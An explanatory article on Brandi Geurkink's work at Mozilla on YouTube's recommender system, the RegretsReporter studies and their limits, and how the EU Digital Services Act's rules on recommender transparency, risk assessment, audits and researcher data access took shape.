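# Brandi Geurkink and the EU Digital Services Act: recommender transparency, audits and the option without profiling

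## Who Brandi Geurkink is and what the law set out to do

Brandi Geurkink is a campaigner and researcher who works on the accountability of technology companies. At the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, she created YouTube Regrets, a campaign begun in 2019 about the videos YouTube recommends, and co-wrote the 2021 study that grew out of it. While the European Union was negotiating the Digital Services Act (DSA), Mozilla used this work to argue for strict rules on recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what a platform shows each user. The DSA, formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. The largest platforms, including YouTube, have the heaviest duties, several of which concern recommendations.

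### Geurkink's career

Before working in technology, Geurkink was an organiser and campaigner at the ONE Campaign in Washington, which works against poverty, and at the International Civil Society Centre in Berlin, according to Mozilla's 2023 notice about her next job. By September 2019 she was writing for Mozilla about YouTube, and when the foundation released its study in July 2021 she was its Senior Manager of Advocacy. Mozilla's profile page, *Brandi Geurkink*, lists her as a Senior Mozilla Fellow for 2022. She was still a fellow at the end of 2023, and by then had led the foundation's advocacy in Europe and the United States for researchers' access to platform data.

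An undated Siegel Family Endowment profile, *Brandi Geurkink*, lists her as a policy fellow at Mozilla, a research fellow at the endowment and a strategic consultant for Reset Tech, a philanthropic organisation concerned with media and democracy. She probably held these three posts together in 2022 or 2023. She also directed a research team at Reset Tech.

Since January 2024 Geurkink has run the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership body for academics, journalists and civil society groups who study technology companies from outside. She told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition*, that the organising began in about 2021, largely in response to Facebook's treatment of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who ran the Ad Observatory project at New York University. Facebook had shut down their accounts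 and sent them legal threats. Geurkink joined the Coalition's board in February 2022, before its public launch that October. In December 2023 it hired her as its first executive director and first employee.

She still held the post in July 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published her reaction to a court ruling in the Coalition's favour. The Coalition had sued the US government in March over a policy of refusing or revoking the visas of foreign researchers and others who work on online platforms. The judge suspended the policy on 14 July, according to the institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. By October the Coalition had more than 590 members, over a third of them in Europe, according to its *Deepening our Work in Europe* (2026). Claire Pershan, who had led Mozilla's European advocacy, joined to run the Coalition's work there as it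 expanded that month.

### How a recommender system works

YouTube's recommender uses what a person has watched and searched for, what other people with similar histories went on to watch, and details of each video such as its title and description. In Mozilla's *Congratulations, YouTube... Now Show Your Work*, Geurkink and Helena McDonald quote a Twitter thread that YouTube posted in October 2019. YouTube wrote that most recommendations are personalised, and that a viewer is likely to get videos similar to the one playing or videos that other people watching it have also enjoyed.

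The software uses these records to make predictions. No system can examine every video on YouTube afresh for every visitor, so recommenders of this size usually narrow the choice quickly to some hundreds of candidates, then score those more carefully. The score predicts whether the person will click, how long they will watch and whether they will press "like". Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes a second prediction, of how likely a video is to break YouTube's Community Guidelines (its rules on content), which YouTube has to balance against the first. The videos with the best scores then appear on the home page and in the "Up next" panel beside the current video, and whatever the viewer does with them becomes data for the next round of predictions.

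A company chooses what its recommender's scores should reward, and in 2019 Mozilla and YouTube disagreed about what YouTube had chosen. Mozilla described the recommender as one of many algorithms that maximise engagement, meaning clicks and viewing time, whatever the consequences. That September, YouTube told critics that its goal was long-term satisfaction rather than engagement, and that it was reducing the spread of borderline videos whether or not they were engaging. Nobody outside the company could check which description was more accurate.

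YouTube's recommendations account for a large amount of viewing on any estimate, though the figure Mozilla used has changed. In 2018 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that at least 70% of viewing time came from recommendations. Mozilla converted this to 250 million hours a day in October 2019 and 700 million hours a day in 2021. The calculation is clear at least for the later figure, which is 70% of the one billion hours a day that YouTube reported. Mozilla said this assumed both inputs were still accurate.

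A view count reveals little about any of this. If a video has 100,000 views, YouTube may have recommended it to ten million people, of whom one in a hundred clicked. Or YouTube may have recommended it to nobody, and the viewers came from a link in a newspaper. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know how many times YouTube recommended the video and how many views came from those recommendations, but YouTube keeps both figures private. The web version of Mozilla's study *YouTube Regrets* gives view counts for the videos that volunteers reported, but acknowledges that it is impossible to tell how many of those views came from the algorithm.

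Personalisation adds a further difficulty, because different users see different recommendations. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who received a Mozilla fellowship in July 2019, had built a tool called AlgoTransparency that collected recommendations without logging in. When the news site Quartz used it to report that YouTube had helped spread a Chinese propaganda video about Hong Kong, YouTube objected that real recommendations depend on the user, that the tool gave a video far down the list the same weight as one at the top, and that the channels it started from did not represent the site. These objections to the method were reasonable, but only YouTube had the data to resolve them, and it offered none beyond a comparison with one more popular video.

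Geurkink has since illustrated the general point with a polluted river. In *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data*, she told Hendrix (2025) that people living downstream of a factory can send a bucket of water to a laboratory, but social media users have no equivalent. If only the companies hold the data, they also decide which questions get answered.

### The 2019 campaign

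YouTube had acknowledged part of the problem before Mozilla's campaign began. In January 2019 it promised to recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, and less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking the Community Guidelines without doing so. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos would stay on the site, and the change would affect less than one percent of its content. News reports that spring and summer still linked the recommender to political radicalisation in Brazil, false cancer cures and the circulation of videos of children among paedophiles.

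In August 2019, Mozilla wrote to YouTube, urging it to work openly with independent researchers. On 10 September it published a call for stories under Geurkink's name. She began by describing how she had searched YouTube for "Did aliens build Stonehenge?" at two in the morning and had been recommended videos about Roswell and the Illuminati ever since. Mozilla asked readers to send in their own "YouTube regrets". It explained in *About YouTube Regrets* that it gave no guidance on what should count, so contributors decided for themselves what was bizarre or dangerous.

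On 15 October Mozilla published 28 of the replies. One person had watched a video about Vikings and then was recommended videos about white supremacy. Another had enjoyed a drag queen's videos on building confidence and then was shown homophobic rants. A third had searched for "fail" videos, which show harmless mishaps, and then got footage of fatal accidents. Mozilla mentioned hundreds of responses in the announcement and later gave the total as more than 2,500 in *YouTube Regrets Reporter*, its entry for the Shorty Awards, a prize for social media work.

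Either total shows that many people recognised the experience, but not how common it was. The contributors had heard Mozilla's appeal and had something to complain about, and nobody counted the recommendations they had no complaint about. Mozilla also picked the 28 stories as "the most representative and alarming", though the most alarming stories may not be representative. It called the stories "anecdotes, not rigorous data" and used that weakness to argue that better evidence would have to come from data that YouTube was not sharing.

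What Mozilla wanted in its place was fairly specific. It had put its proposals to YouTube at a meeting in late September, and it set them out in October in an unsigned post on its campaign, for which Mozilla drew up a list of what researchers lacked:

- A large, representative sample of public videos, with the number of times YouTube had recommended each one, the number of views that resulted, and whether anyone had reported the video or YouTube had considered removing it.
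- Tools for simulation, including research accounts that could be given an invented viewing history, so that a researcher could follow the path of recommendations that a particular kind of viewer would see.
- An archive of past videos, and a looser limit on how much data a researcher's software could request from YouTube.

In the same post, Mozilla urged YouTube to go beyond "audit the algorithm" efforts. It wanted researchers to study how uploads, recommendations and their effects on communities influence one another, which they could not learn from inspecting the software alone. According to Mozilla, YouTube acknowledged the problem at the meeting, described what it was already doing about borderline videos and indicated that it was working to become more open. YouTube had released no data to independent researchers by the time of the post. In 2021 Mozilla reported that YouTube was still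 no more open about how its algorithm worked.

In early December 2019, YouTube announced that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what people in the United States watched. Mozilla credits Geurkink and McDonald with the reply, *Congratulations, YouTube... Now Show Your Work*, which objected that such a percentage hides the scale. Even half of one percent of a billion hours a day would be five million hours of borderline video, if the rest of the world resembled the United States. Outsiders also couldn't test the figure, because YouTube alone decided which videos were borderline and did not publish the classification.

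Most of the post lists 14 statements that YouTube made over 22 months in response to outside research and reporting. Geurkink and McDonald found that YouTube repeatedly either announced changes to its algorithm with almost no detail or cited internal data against a study and withheld the data. The clearest case came in August 2019, when the *New York Times* reported on YouTube and the far right in Brazil. YouTube told the newspaper that its internal figures contradicted the researchers' findings, but declined to provide them. In another case, from June of that year, researchers had mainly used a feature that displayed "related channels" to trace how YouTube's recommendations led viewers to videos of children. YouTube removed the feature while the *Times* was asking for comment, saying that few people used it, and the researchers could not continue.

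The inventory is a campaign document, with mocking labels such as "We changed the algorithm. Trust us", and its description of every response as evasive or dismissive is too sweeping. In the Brazilian case, YouTube confirmed the newspaper's findings about false medical claims on the Zika virus and said it would change its search results. A later entry, added when Mozilla had extended the list to 22, records that Google did not answer a request for comment. The inventory's complaint about evidence still holds, because nobody outside the company could verify the figures YouTube gave. It told reporters in August 2019 that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States, and by early 2020 it claimed a 70% fall in the time people spent on them.

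Mozilla then set out to collect data without YouTube's help. In September 2020 it launched RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report videos they regretted watching. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, who wrote Mozilla's 2022 follow-up study, credit Geurkink's leadership in developing the extension.

### The Digital Services Act

While Mozilla was asking YouTube to share data voluntarily, the EU was preparing to make some disclosure compulsory. Its existing rules for online services dated from 2000 and dealt largely with when a company is liable for illegal material its users post. The DSA kept the core of those rules and added duties about how platforms run their services, with more for bigger platforms.

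The strictest duties apply to a *very large online platform*, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces these duties itself. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to legal scholar Steve Peers's summary of the law.

Such a platform must look for four groups of *systemic risks* under Article 34 of the DSA: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. These risks may arise from the service's design, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. A platform therefore has to consider what its recommender does with lawful videos too. This was important for Mozilla's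 purposes because many of the videos in its stories were lawful, and some may have broken none of YouTube's rules. A law confined to illegal content would not have covered those videos.

The EU's data protection law defines *profiling* as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A YouTube home page built from someone's viewing history involves profiling, but a list of the day's most-watched videos that is the same for every visitor does not.

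The Commission, which is the EU's executive and drafts its laws, proposed the DSA in December 2020. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position in November 2021 and the Parliament in January 2022. Their negotiators, with the Commission mediating, reached a political agreement in April 2022. The Parliament approved the result in July, and the Council completed the adoption in October. Because the DSA is a regulation, it binds companies directly, without a separate law in each country. The first of the largest platforms had to comply from late August 2023. RegretsReporter was three months old when the Commission published its draft. Mozilla released the volunteers' results in July 2021, before the Council and the Parliament had settled their positions, so both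 could still change the text.

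## What the volunteers' data showed and how it reached legislators

RegretsReporter counted all the videos people watched, a figure the 2019 stories had lacked. This let Mozilla calculate a *regret rate*, the number of videos that volunteers reported per 10,000 they watched, and compare it between recommendations and searches or between countries. Jesse McCrosky and Geurkink wrote up the results in Mozilla's July 2021 study, *YouTube Regrets*. Reset Tech, where Geurkink later worked, paid for the research.

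### How Mozilla collected and reviewed the reports

Volunteers installed the extension in Firefox or Chrome and used YouTube as usual. To report a video they regretted watching, they clicked an icon and filled in a form. The extension sent Mozilla the video's title, description, link and view count, along with how they had reached it (through a recommendation, a search or some other way). Volunteers could add a category, a comment and a rating of how serious the problem was. They could also send a record of up to the last five YouTube pages they had opened in the previous five hours.

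The extension automatically counted the videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. This let Mozilla calculate the share of videos reached through recommendations that volunteers regretted, and the same share for videos reached through searches. The counts included videos watched by volunteers who never reported anything.

A test group began using the extension in July 2020, the public version followed in September, and Mozilla's dataset ends on 31 May 2021. By then, 37,380 people in 190 countries had installed the extension, and 1,662 of them, about one in 22, had filed a total of 3,362 reports from 91 countries.

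Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, far more than the 65 from the next most active person. It also stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, reasoning that people had installed the extension to file reports and that these volunteers were no longer using it. The cut-off is reasonable, but it raises the regret rates somewhat by removing viewing from the denominator.

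Mozilla also wanted people who hadn't reported the videos to judge them. A working group of specialists in online harms, free expression and technology policy spent three months writing questions based on YouTube's Community Guidelines. Between 7 and 15 June, 41 research assistants employed by the University of Exeter used the questions to assess 1,141 of the reports, about a third. They decided whether each video should be on YouTube, whether YouTube should recommend it and, if not, which guideline it might break. When a report included a trail of what the volunteer had been watching, they also judged whether the regretted video was related to it.

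### The regret rates

Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. The table shows this comparison and two others, each with the difference Mozilla stated and the difference calculated from the published figures.

| Comparison | Higher figure | Lower figure | Difference implied | Difference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
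| Regrets per 10,000 videos: recommended against searched | 13.9 | 9.6 | 45% | 40% |
| Regrets per 10,000 videos: countries whose main language is not English against the rest | 17.5 | 11.0 | 59% | 60% |
| Median views per day: regretted videos against others the volunteers watched | 5,794 | 3,312 | 75% | 70% |

Mozilla seems to have rounded its percentages to the nearest ten, which would explain all three. The rounding understates its own case on recommendations.

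Mozilla gave equal prominence to its finding that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos. That figure means little alone, because YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing time. A recommender no worse than the rest of the site would therefore also produce about 70% of the regrets. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of reports and the other a share of viewing time, and YouTube's older figure covers all its users. Still, the 71% mostly reflects how much people rely on recommendations. The regret rates are better evidence because they adjust for that.

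Even the rates don't isolate what the algorithm did wrong. People who search have already chosen a subject, so they are probably less likely to be unpleasantly surprised than people who accept a suggestion. Any system that offers people things they did not ask for would probably produce some gap between the two, and the study does not show how much of the 45% comes from this effect.

The difference between countries was larger. The rate was above 20 in Brazil, Germany and France, and the United States was the only mainly English-speaking country among the 14 with the highest rates. Mozilla acknowledged that people in different countries may use the internet differently or be more willing to report videos. But it also had grounds to suspect YouTube, because the company had introduced its measures against borderline videos first in the United States and other English-speaking markets, and Mozilla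 knew of no figures from YouTube on how well they worked outside the United States. This was probably the most relevant result for legislators in Brussels, since Germany and France are the EU's two most populous countries and most other members also have a main language other than English.

### How bad the reported videos were

The research assistants concluded that 12.2% of the videos they reviewed, give or take about two percentage points, should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. Misinformation, including about Covid-19, made up roughly a third of the problems they identified. YouTube recommended extreme right-wing channels to one volunteer who mainly watched wilderness survival videos. The volunteer reported a video with an unfounded claim of ballot-buying linked to the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar. Another volunteer reported a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*.

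The reviewers therefore had no such objection to about seven in eight of the videos, many of which may have been upsetting or merely annoying. Mozilla argued that harm often comes from what YouTube shows a person over time, which nobody can see by judging videos one by one. That may be true, but only the 12.2% figure relies on someone other than the complainant assessing the videos, and Mozilla acknowledged that these reviewers were not experts in misinformation or illegal content.

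If the 12.2% also holds for recommended videos taken separately, then reviewers would judge unfit about 1.7 of the 13.9 videos that volunteers reported per 10,000 recommended videos. At these rates, someone who watched ten recommended videos a day would report one about every ten weeks, and would report one that reviewers would judge unfit about every 19 months.

The true rate of unfit videos is probably higher, because volunteers will not have reported every bad video they saw. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules, ten times the 1.7. Mozilla was somewhat reassured that its rate of 13.9 did not exceed YouTube's 17. The comparison is weak support for Mozilla's figure, because YouTube was counting videos that broke its rules and most of the videos Mozilla's volunteers regretted apparently did not.

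The assistants' judgements suggest another gap between languages, in videos about the pandemic. Among the videos they considered unfit, 36% of those in languages other than English were about Covid-19, compared with 14% of those in English. But these percentages come from splitting a small group in two, since 12.2% of 1,141 is only about 139 videos.

By 1 June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported were no longer on YouTube. They had a combined 160 million views when the volunteers reported them. YouTube had removed several for breaking its Community Guidelines, which is the study's most direct evidence that YouTube recommended videos its own rules prohibited. Not all 189 can be counted as such evidence, because some had gone after copyright claims or because the uploader had deleted them or made them private, and in nearly 40% of the cases Mozilla analysed, YouTube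 displayed only "video unavailable".

Where volunteers had sent a trail, the assistants judged 43.3% of the regretted recommendations to be completely unrelated to the videos before them. One person was watching an Art Garfunkel music video when YouTube recommended a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. But YouTube draws on a much longer history than a five-page trail, so a recommendation that looked random may have reflected something the person watched the week before. Mozilla also had no comparable figure for recommendations that nobody regretted, which may be unrelated just as often.

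### The study's limits and YouTube's reply

Mozilla acknowledged the study's main weaknesses. The volunteers chose to take part, so they may not resemble other users. People differ in how readily they report a video and in what they count as a regret, a term Mozilla deliberately left undefined. Because the study was observational, it could not show why YouTube recommended a particular video to a particular person.

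Mozilla's recruitment of volunteers makes the first weakness worse. According to its Shorty Awards entry, Mozilla recruited through its supporters, partner organisations and advertisements, and framed the problem by asking people whether their recommendations were "sometimes lies? Conspiracy theories? Or just weird as hell?" People who answered yes were the most likely to install the extension, so the overall regret rate is a poor guide to YouTube's users in general. The comparison between recommendations and searches is more reliable because the data for both came from the same pool of volunteers, although volunteers who already distrusted recommendations might have been quicker to report them.

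Mozilla started with eight research questions and could answer five. One of the three it had to drop was whether particular ways of using YouTube lead people to regrettable videos. This question is behind the idea of the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations draw a viewer step by step towards more extreme material. The study opens with the story of a 13-year-old boy who joined the far right after following such recommendations, but the extension's data cannot show how often this happens.

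Geurkink publicly claimed more than the study could support. In Mozilla's press release, she called on YouTube to admit that its algorithm "is designed in a way that harms and misinforms people". The results are consistent with that claim, but they cannot show why YouTube recommended any given video, so they cannot establish what the company designed its software to do. The removed videos provide better support for her other main claim, that YouTube recommends videos that violate its own policies.

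YouTube replied on the day of publication, telling the technology news site TNW (2021) that it had made more than 30 changes in the past year to reduce recommendations of harmful content, and that borderline videos reached through recommendations were now "significantly below 1%" of viewing. It said its systems used surveys of what viewers wanted to watch, and it welcomed further research. YouTube also said its surveys found users satisfied, according to *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen*, a news report reposted by Pollack Media. The company objected that it could not properly review Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" or the validity of Mozilla's data.

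The objection to the definition is fair, and Fortune (2021) made a similar one, along with criticism of the small sample. But YouTube had not published a usable definition of "borderline" either. The two sides' numbers are compatible, since a regret rate of 13.9 per 10,000 is 0.14%, well under YouTube's 1%, and the reviewers judged only a fraction of those videos unfit. The two sides disagreed about whether a rate of that size is acceptable on a site as large as YouTube.

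Academic research from the same year also gives reason for caution about the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead people down a rabbit hole of extreme videos. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (August 2021), followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos, and concluded that people's viewing on YouTube reflected preferences they also showed elsewhere on the web. Annie Chen and colleagues, in *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube* (February 2021), which Mozilla lists among its references, found that YouTube often recommended alternative and extremist channels to people already watching them and rarely to anyone else.

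Both studies covered political extremism in the United States, so they don't contradict Mozilla's finding that people regret recommended videos more often than searched ones. But they do weaken the more dramatic claim that the algorithm leads ordinary viewers to extremes. All of this evidence describes YouTube between 2016 and 2021.

### The 2022 test of user controls

YouTube also answered complaints by saying that users could manage recommendations themselves, with buttons such as "Dislike" and "Don't Recommend Channel". Ricks and McCrosky tested this with a new version of the extension. Between December 2021 and June 2022, it collected data donated by 22,722 people on 567,880,195 recommendations, about 25,000 per person.

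The researchers looked at what people were recommended after using one of the buttons, for example whether someone who rejected a video about guns kept getting similar ones. Half a billion recommendations were too many to compare by hand, so the team worked with researchers at the University of Exeter and used a machine-learning model to measure how similar two videos were. They also surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had.

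Many people surveyed felt that the buttons did nothing. The data showed that the buttons had some effect, but Mozilla called it "negligible" and reported that most unwanted videos still got through. One participant asked for no more firearm videos and was soon recommended more. "Don't Recommend Channel" worked better than "Dislike", though neither was fully effective, so "negligible" seems too strong for all of the controls together.

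This study improved on the 2021 one by recording what YouTube recommended whether or not anyone complained. The result therefore depended much less on who chose to file a report, though the donors were still volunteers. But the study came too late to affect the main content of the DSA, because the EU's negotiators reached a political agreement in April 2022, two months before the data collection ended.

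### What reached the legislators

Mozilla states in its awards entry that the Commission's impact assessment for the DSA cited Mozilla's research, and that European policymakers invited the organisation to contribute to amendments on the transparency of recommender systems.

The European Commission cited Mozilla's YouTube Regrets campaign, but not the volunteers' results. Its *Impact Assessment* (2020), which sets out the evidence and options behind the draft law, is dated 15 December 2020, nearly seven months before Mozilla published those results. In a passage on how hard it is to study platforms' algorithms from outside, the Commission's staff mention "research projects and civil society experiments". A footnote gives a few examples: Chaslot's AlgoTransparency, the campaign's web page, and a site that collects data on Airbnb listings. The campaign page presented the 2019 stories. The awards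 entry is about the extension, so a reader could easily assume that the Commission had relied on the extension's data.

The Commission used these examples to show what outsiders could not do. Its staff wrote that such projects take a lot of effort, sometimes break the platforms' terms of service, and cover only particular platforms. They added that the projects fail to capture how the software, its users and the company's rules affect one another over time, and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Mozilla had made much the same argument in October 2019, but the Commission had other sources for it. It cited academic work by Paddy Leerssen and by Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, and replies to a public consultation that drew nearly 3,000 contributions.

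The citation is therefore evidence that the Commission's staff knew of Mozilla's campaign while they were preparing the law and found it a useful illustration, but not that the campaign changed the draft. Mozilla Festival's *The EU Digital Services Act* (2021), which describes a session in March, came closer to suggesting that it did. It said the draft "closely mirrors" the policy vision that Mozilla and its allies had set out over two years. Mozilla may have persuaded the Commission, but the two would also match closely if both had drawn on the same research and allies.

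Mozilla is the only source for the claim about amendments, and the entry names no policymaker, meeting or amendment. The claim is plausible because Mozilla was in contact with the people negotiating the text. Mozilla (2021) announced a public discussion of the DSA's audit rules, scheduled for 11 May 2021, with Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament. As a shadow rapporteur, Geese negotiated the law for her political group in the Parliament's internal market committee. The other panellists were Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow, and Ben Wagner of Delft University of Technology. Owen Bennett, a Mozilla policy manager who contributed to the 2021 study, was due to open the event. Geurkink was not listed as a speaker, and the study would not be published for another two months.

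Direct evidence that members of the Parliament used the 2021 findings is harder to find. Mozilla had good reason to publicise such use, but its awards entry mentions no speech, hearing or amendment that used the figures. The entry does list 177 news articles in 30 countries, a *Washington Post* editorial centred on the research, and a series of posts in which YouTube explained more about its algorithm. Mozilla presents those posts as a result of the project but gives no evidence that the study prompted them.

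Legislators had other reasons to be concerned about recommendations. In April 2021, before the study came out, US Senator Chris Coons asked YouTube at a hearing to commit to publishing how many times it recommended each video, a figure Mozilla had requested in 2019. YouTube's representative would not commit. In September, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation (2021) and other organisations wrote to the internal market committee asking for amendments to ensure effective oversight of large platforms' algorithms.

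In November, the Parliament heard from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. Anna Cavazzini, the committee's chair, responded in a statement on the Parliament's website that the law had to address recommender algorithms, so that people could see why they were shown certain content and choose a chronological order instead. Mozilla had recommended a similar choice in July, but Cavazzini cited Haugen's testimony and the leaked files as evidence for it.

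## Four demands and what became of them in the law

Mozilla's July 2021 study ended with five recommendations to platforms, including YouTube, and three to policymakers. These included four main demands about recommender systems: public information on how they work, regular risk assessment, independent audits, and a way to switch personalisation off. The Commission's December 2020 draft already dealt with all four in some form, and Mozilla acknowledged in the study that the draft proposed transparency rules and access to data.

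Mozilla's recommendations to policymakers covered audits, data access, legal protection for researchers, and rules suited to the particular risks of recommender systems. It requested figures on borderline videos and an opt-out from personalisation only in its recommendations to platforms.

In May 2021, two months before the study, Mozilla (2021) published a position paper on the draft law. Mozilla's summary of the paper covers risk assessment and audits but does not mention public information about recommender systems or an option without profiling. Its transparency priorities were archives of online advertisements and data for researchers.

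### Information about how recommendations work

In its most specific request, Mozilla asked YouTube to define "borderline content", explain what it does with such videos (ranking them lower, for example), and publish how many there are and how often it recommends them. Mozilla wanted this information broken down by country and language and put on a dedicated site, so that people would not have to search the terms of service for it.

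The draft required much less. Under its Article 29, very large platforms had to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. In *Recommender Systems in the EU*, the legal scholar Sebastian Felix Schwemer (2021) pointed out that the draft did not define main parameters, which left platforms some discretion, and that a general description would be enough. Users would have no right to an explanation of why a particular video had appeared.

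Other organisations also found the draft too weak. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021), which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, called for more safeguards on recommender systems. It recommended presenting information about these systems separately from the terms and conditions, which average users struggle to understand. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in *Digital Services Act* (2021), complained that platforms revealed so little that nobody could properly examine their influence. According to Schwemer, the group also wanted the rules to cover every online platform.

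The Parliament and the Council agreed to widen the duty. Article 27 of the final law, in the text printed by the Council of the EU, applies to online platforms in general, though the law exempts small companies. Platforms must explain why their systems suggest certain information, and give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A list of twenty signals that doesn't show which ones count most would therefore not be enough.

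Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, but the explanation need not include any figures. It must be somewhat more detailed than YouTube's 2019 explanation of its recommendations, but a platform can comply without defining borderline content or revealing how often it recommends any video. Under Article 40, regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender systems, but the platform does not have to publish what it tells them.

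### Risk assessment

Mozilla wanted platforms to continuously identify and manage the risks of their recommender systems, considering how likely and how serious each harm would be. In the position paper, it welcomed the draft's approach to risk but asked for more clarity about which risks platforms should assess and how.

The draft already required the largest platforms to assess their risks every year. Article 26 named recommender systems among the things they had to consider, and Article 27 listed changes to recommender systems among the possible remedies. Articles 34 and 35 of the final law keep both points, so Mozilla's later study cannot explain why the law mentions recommender systems here. The negotiators did change the scope of the assessment:

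| Subject | Draft Article 26 | Final Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | How the service functions and how people use it | Also its design, including its algorithms |
| Fundamental rights | Four named rights | All fundamental rights, with seven groups named as examples |
| Public health, minors, elections and public security | Harm from intentional manipulation of the service | Any actual or foreseeable harm |
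| Weighing of risks | "Significant" risks only | Severity and probability |
| Timing | Once a year | Once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| Countries and languages | No mention | Platforms must consider regional and linguistic differences |

The change on public health and elections matters most for videos like those Mozilla's volunteers reported. The draft treated harm to public health or elections as a separate systemic risk only if someone had deliberately manipulated the service, for example with fake accounts. But somebody might upload a video making a false claim about a vaccine that they sincerely believe, and YouTube might recommend it because people keep watching. Under the draft, a platform could have argued that it did not need to assess the harm to public health because nobody had manipulated the service. The final text requires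 platforms to assess such harm even without manipulation.

Two other changes resemble Mozilla's requests. In its study, Mozilla had asked for assessments that considered probability and magnitude, and the final law requires platforms to consider probability and severity. Mozilla had also found more regrets in countries where English is not the main language, and the law now asks platforms to consider linguistic differences. These changes may not have come from Mozilla, however, since the EU has 24 official languages and its own reasons to ask about linguistic differences, and considering both probability and severity is standard in risk management.

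European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, wanted platforms to assess their effects on human rights instead of carrying out a risk assessment. Its policy adviser Jan Penfrat argued in *Digital Services Act* (2021), a guide for members of the Parliament, that "risk" was too vague a standard to hold platforms to. EDRi also supported amendments that extended the list of rights and made platforms consider the design of their technology. The final law does both but keeps the risk assessment.

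Penfrat also warned against letting companies play down their own risks. EU data protection law had left companies to decide alone whether their use of data was risky enough to need a full assessment, which EDRi considered a significant loophole. Under the DSA, platforms still assess their own risks, and a yearly independent audit is one of the checks on how well they do so.

### Audits and access for researchers

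Mozilla used the word "audit" for two activities. In the July 2021 study, it meant an investigation of the recommender system by regulators or public-interest researchers, who would be able to test the system, read its source code, examine its training data and learn which metrics it optimises. In the position paper, it meant the audits in the draft law, which check whether a company has met its legal obligations.

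A researcher and a compliance auditor can reach different conclusions about the same platform. A researcher might create accounts that behave like teenagers interested in dieting, and find that YouTube soon recommends videos about extreme weight loss. An auditor would examine whether YouTube had assessed the risks to minors and taken reasonable measures against them. YouTube could pass the audit despite the researcher's findings, since the law requires reasonable and effective measures but does not require a platform to eliminate every harmful recommendation. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, also noted this possibility in *Priorities for the Digital Services Act Trilogues* (2022), its paper on the final negotiations.

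Mozilla called the audits in the draft "third-party". AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) reserved that term for investigations like their own and called the DSA's audits "second-party". "Second-party" seems more accurate because the platform hires and pays the auditor.

That arrangement was in the draft and remained after the negotiations. Draft Article 28 required a yearly audit by an independent, competent and objective organisation at the platform's expense, but it gave almost no detail on what independence meant. Mozilla worried that the audits would become a "tick-box exercise" and asked for common standards and a clearer account of what auditors should examine. Mozilla also discussed these rules with Alexandra Geese that May.

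Article 37 of the final law is much more detailed:

- An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the matters audited in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- An auditor cannot work for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.
- The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, admit it to its premises and answer its questions.
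- If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why in its report.
- The Commission can set binding rules on audit procedures, methods and report templates.

AlgorithmWatch had supported the Parliament's changes on auditors' independence. The Commission's power to set rules on audit methods is closest to what Mozilla had requested, since the draft only encouraged voluntary industry standards. These rules make it harder for a platform to choose an auditor that will defer to it or to withhold evidence from the auditor. They don't give the auditor a reason to look for problems beyond the legal checklist. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found the first reports, mostly by large accounting firms, "not very ambitious".

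Researchers got a separate right to data in Article 40. The draft had limited it to people affiliated with academic institutions, and Mozilla asked in its position paper for a definition "broader than just university faculty". Under the final law, researchers from research organisations qualify, including those at non-profit institutes outside universities. They can request data to study systemic risks and to assess whether a platform's measures against those risks work, a purpose the draft did not include. A second provision gives other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is public on the platform.

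An advocacy organisation such as Mozilla would probably have to use the second provision, because research is not its main purpose. It could not then obtain the figure it had wanted since 2019, the number of times YouTube recommends each video, because that figure is not public. A researcher at a qualifying institute could request it, but YouTube could ask the regulator to change the request, arguing that the data would expose trade secrets. Article 40 gives researchers a right to "data" but does not mention source code, training data or the chance to run experiments, so whether they can get what Mozilla described depends on how regulators interpret the article.

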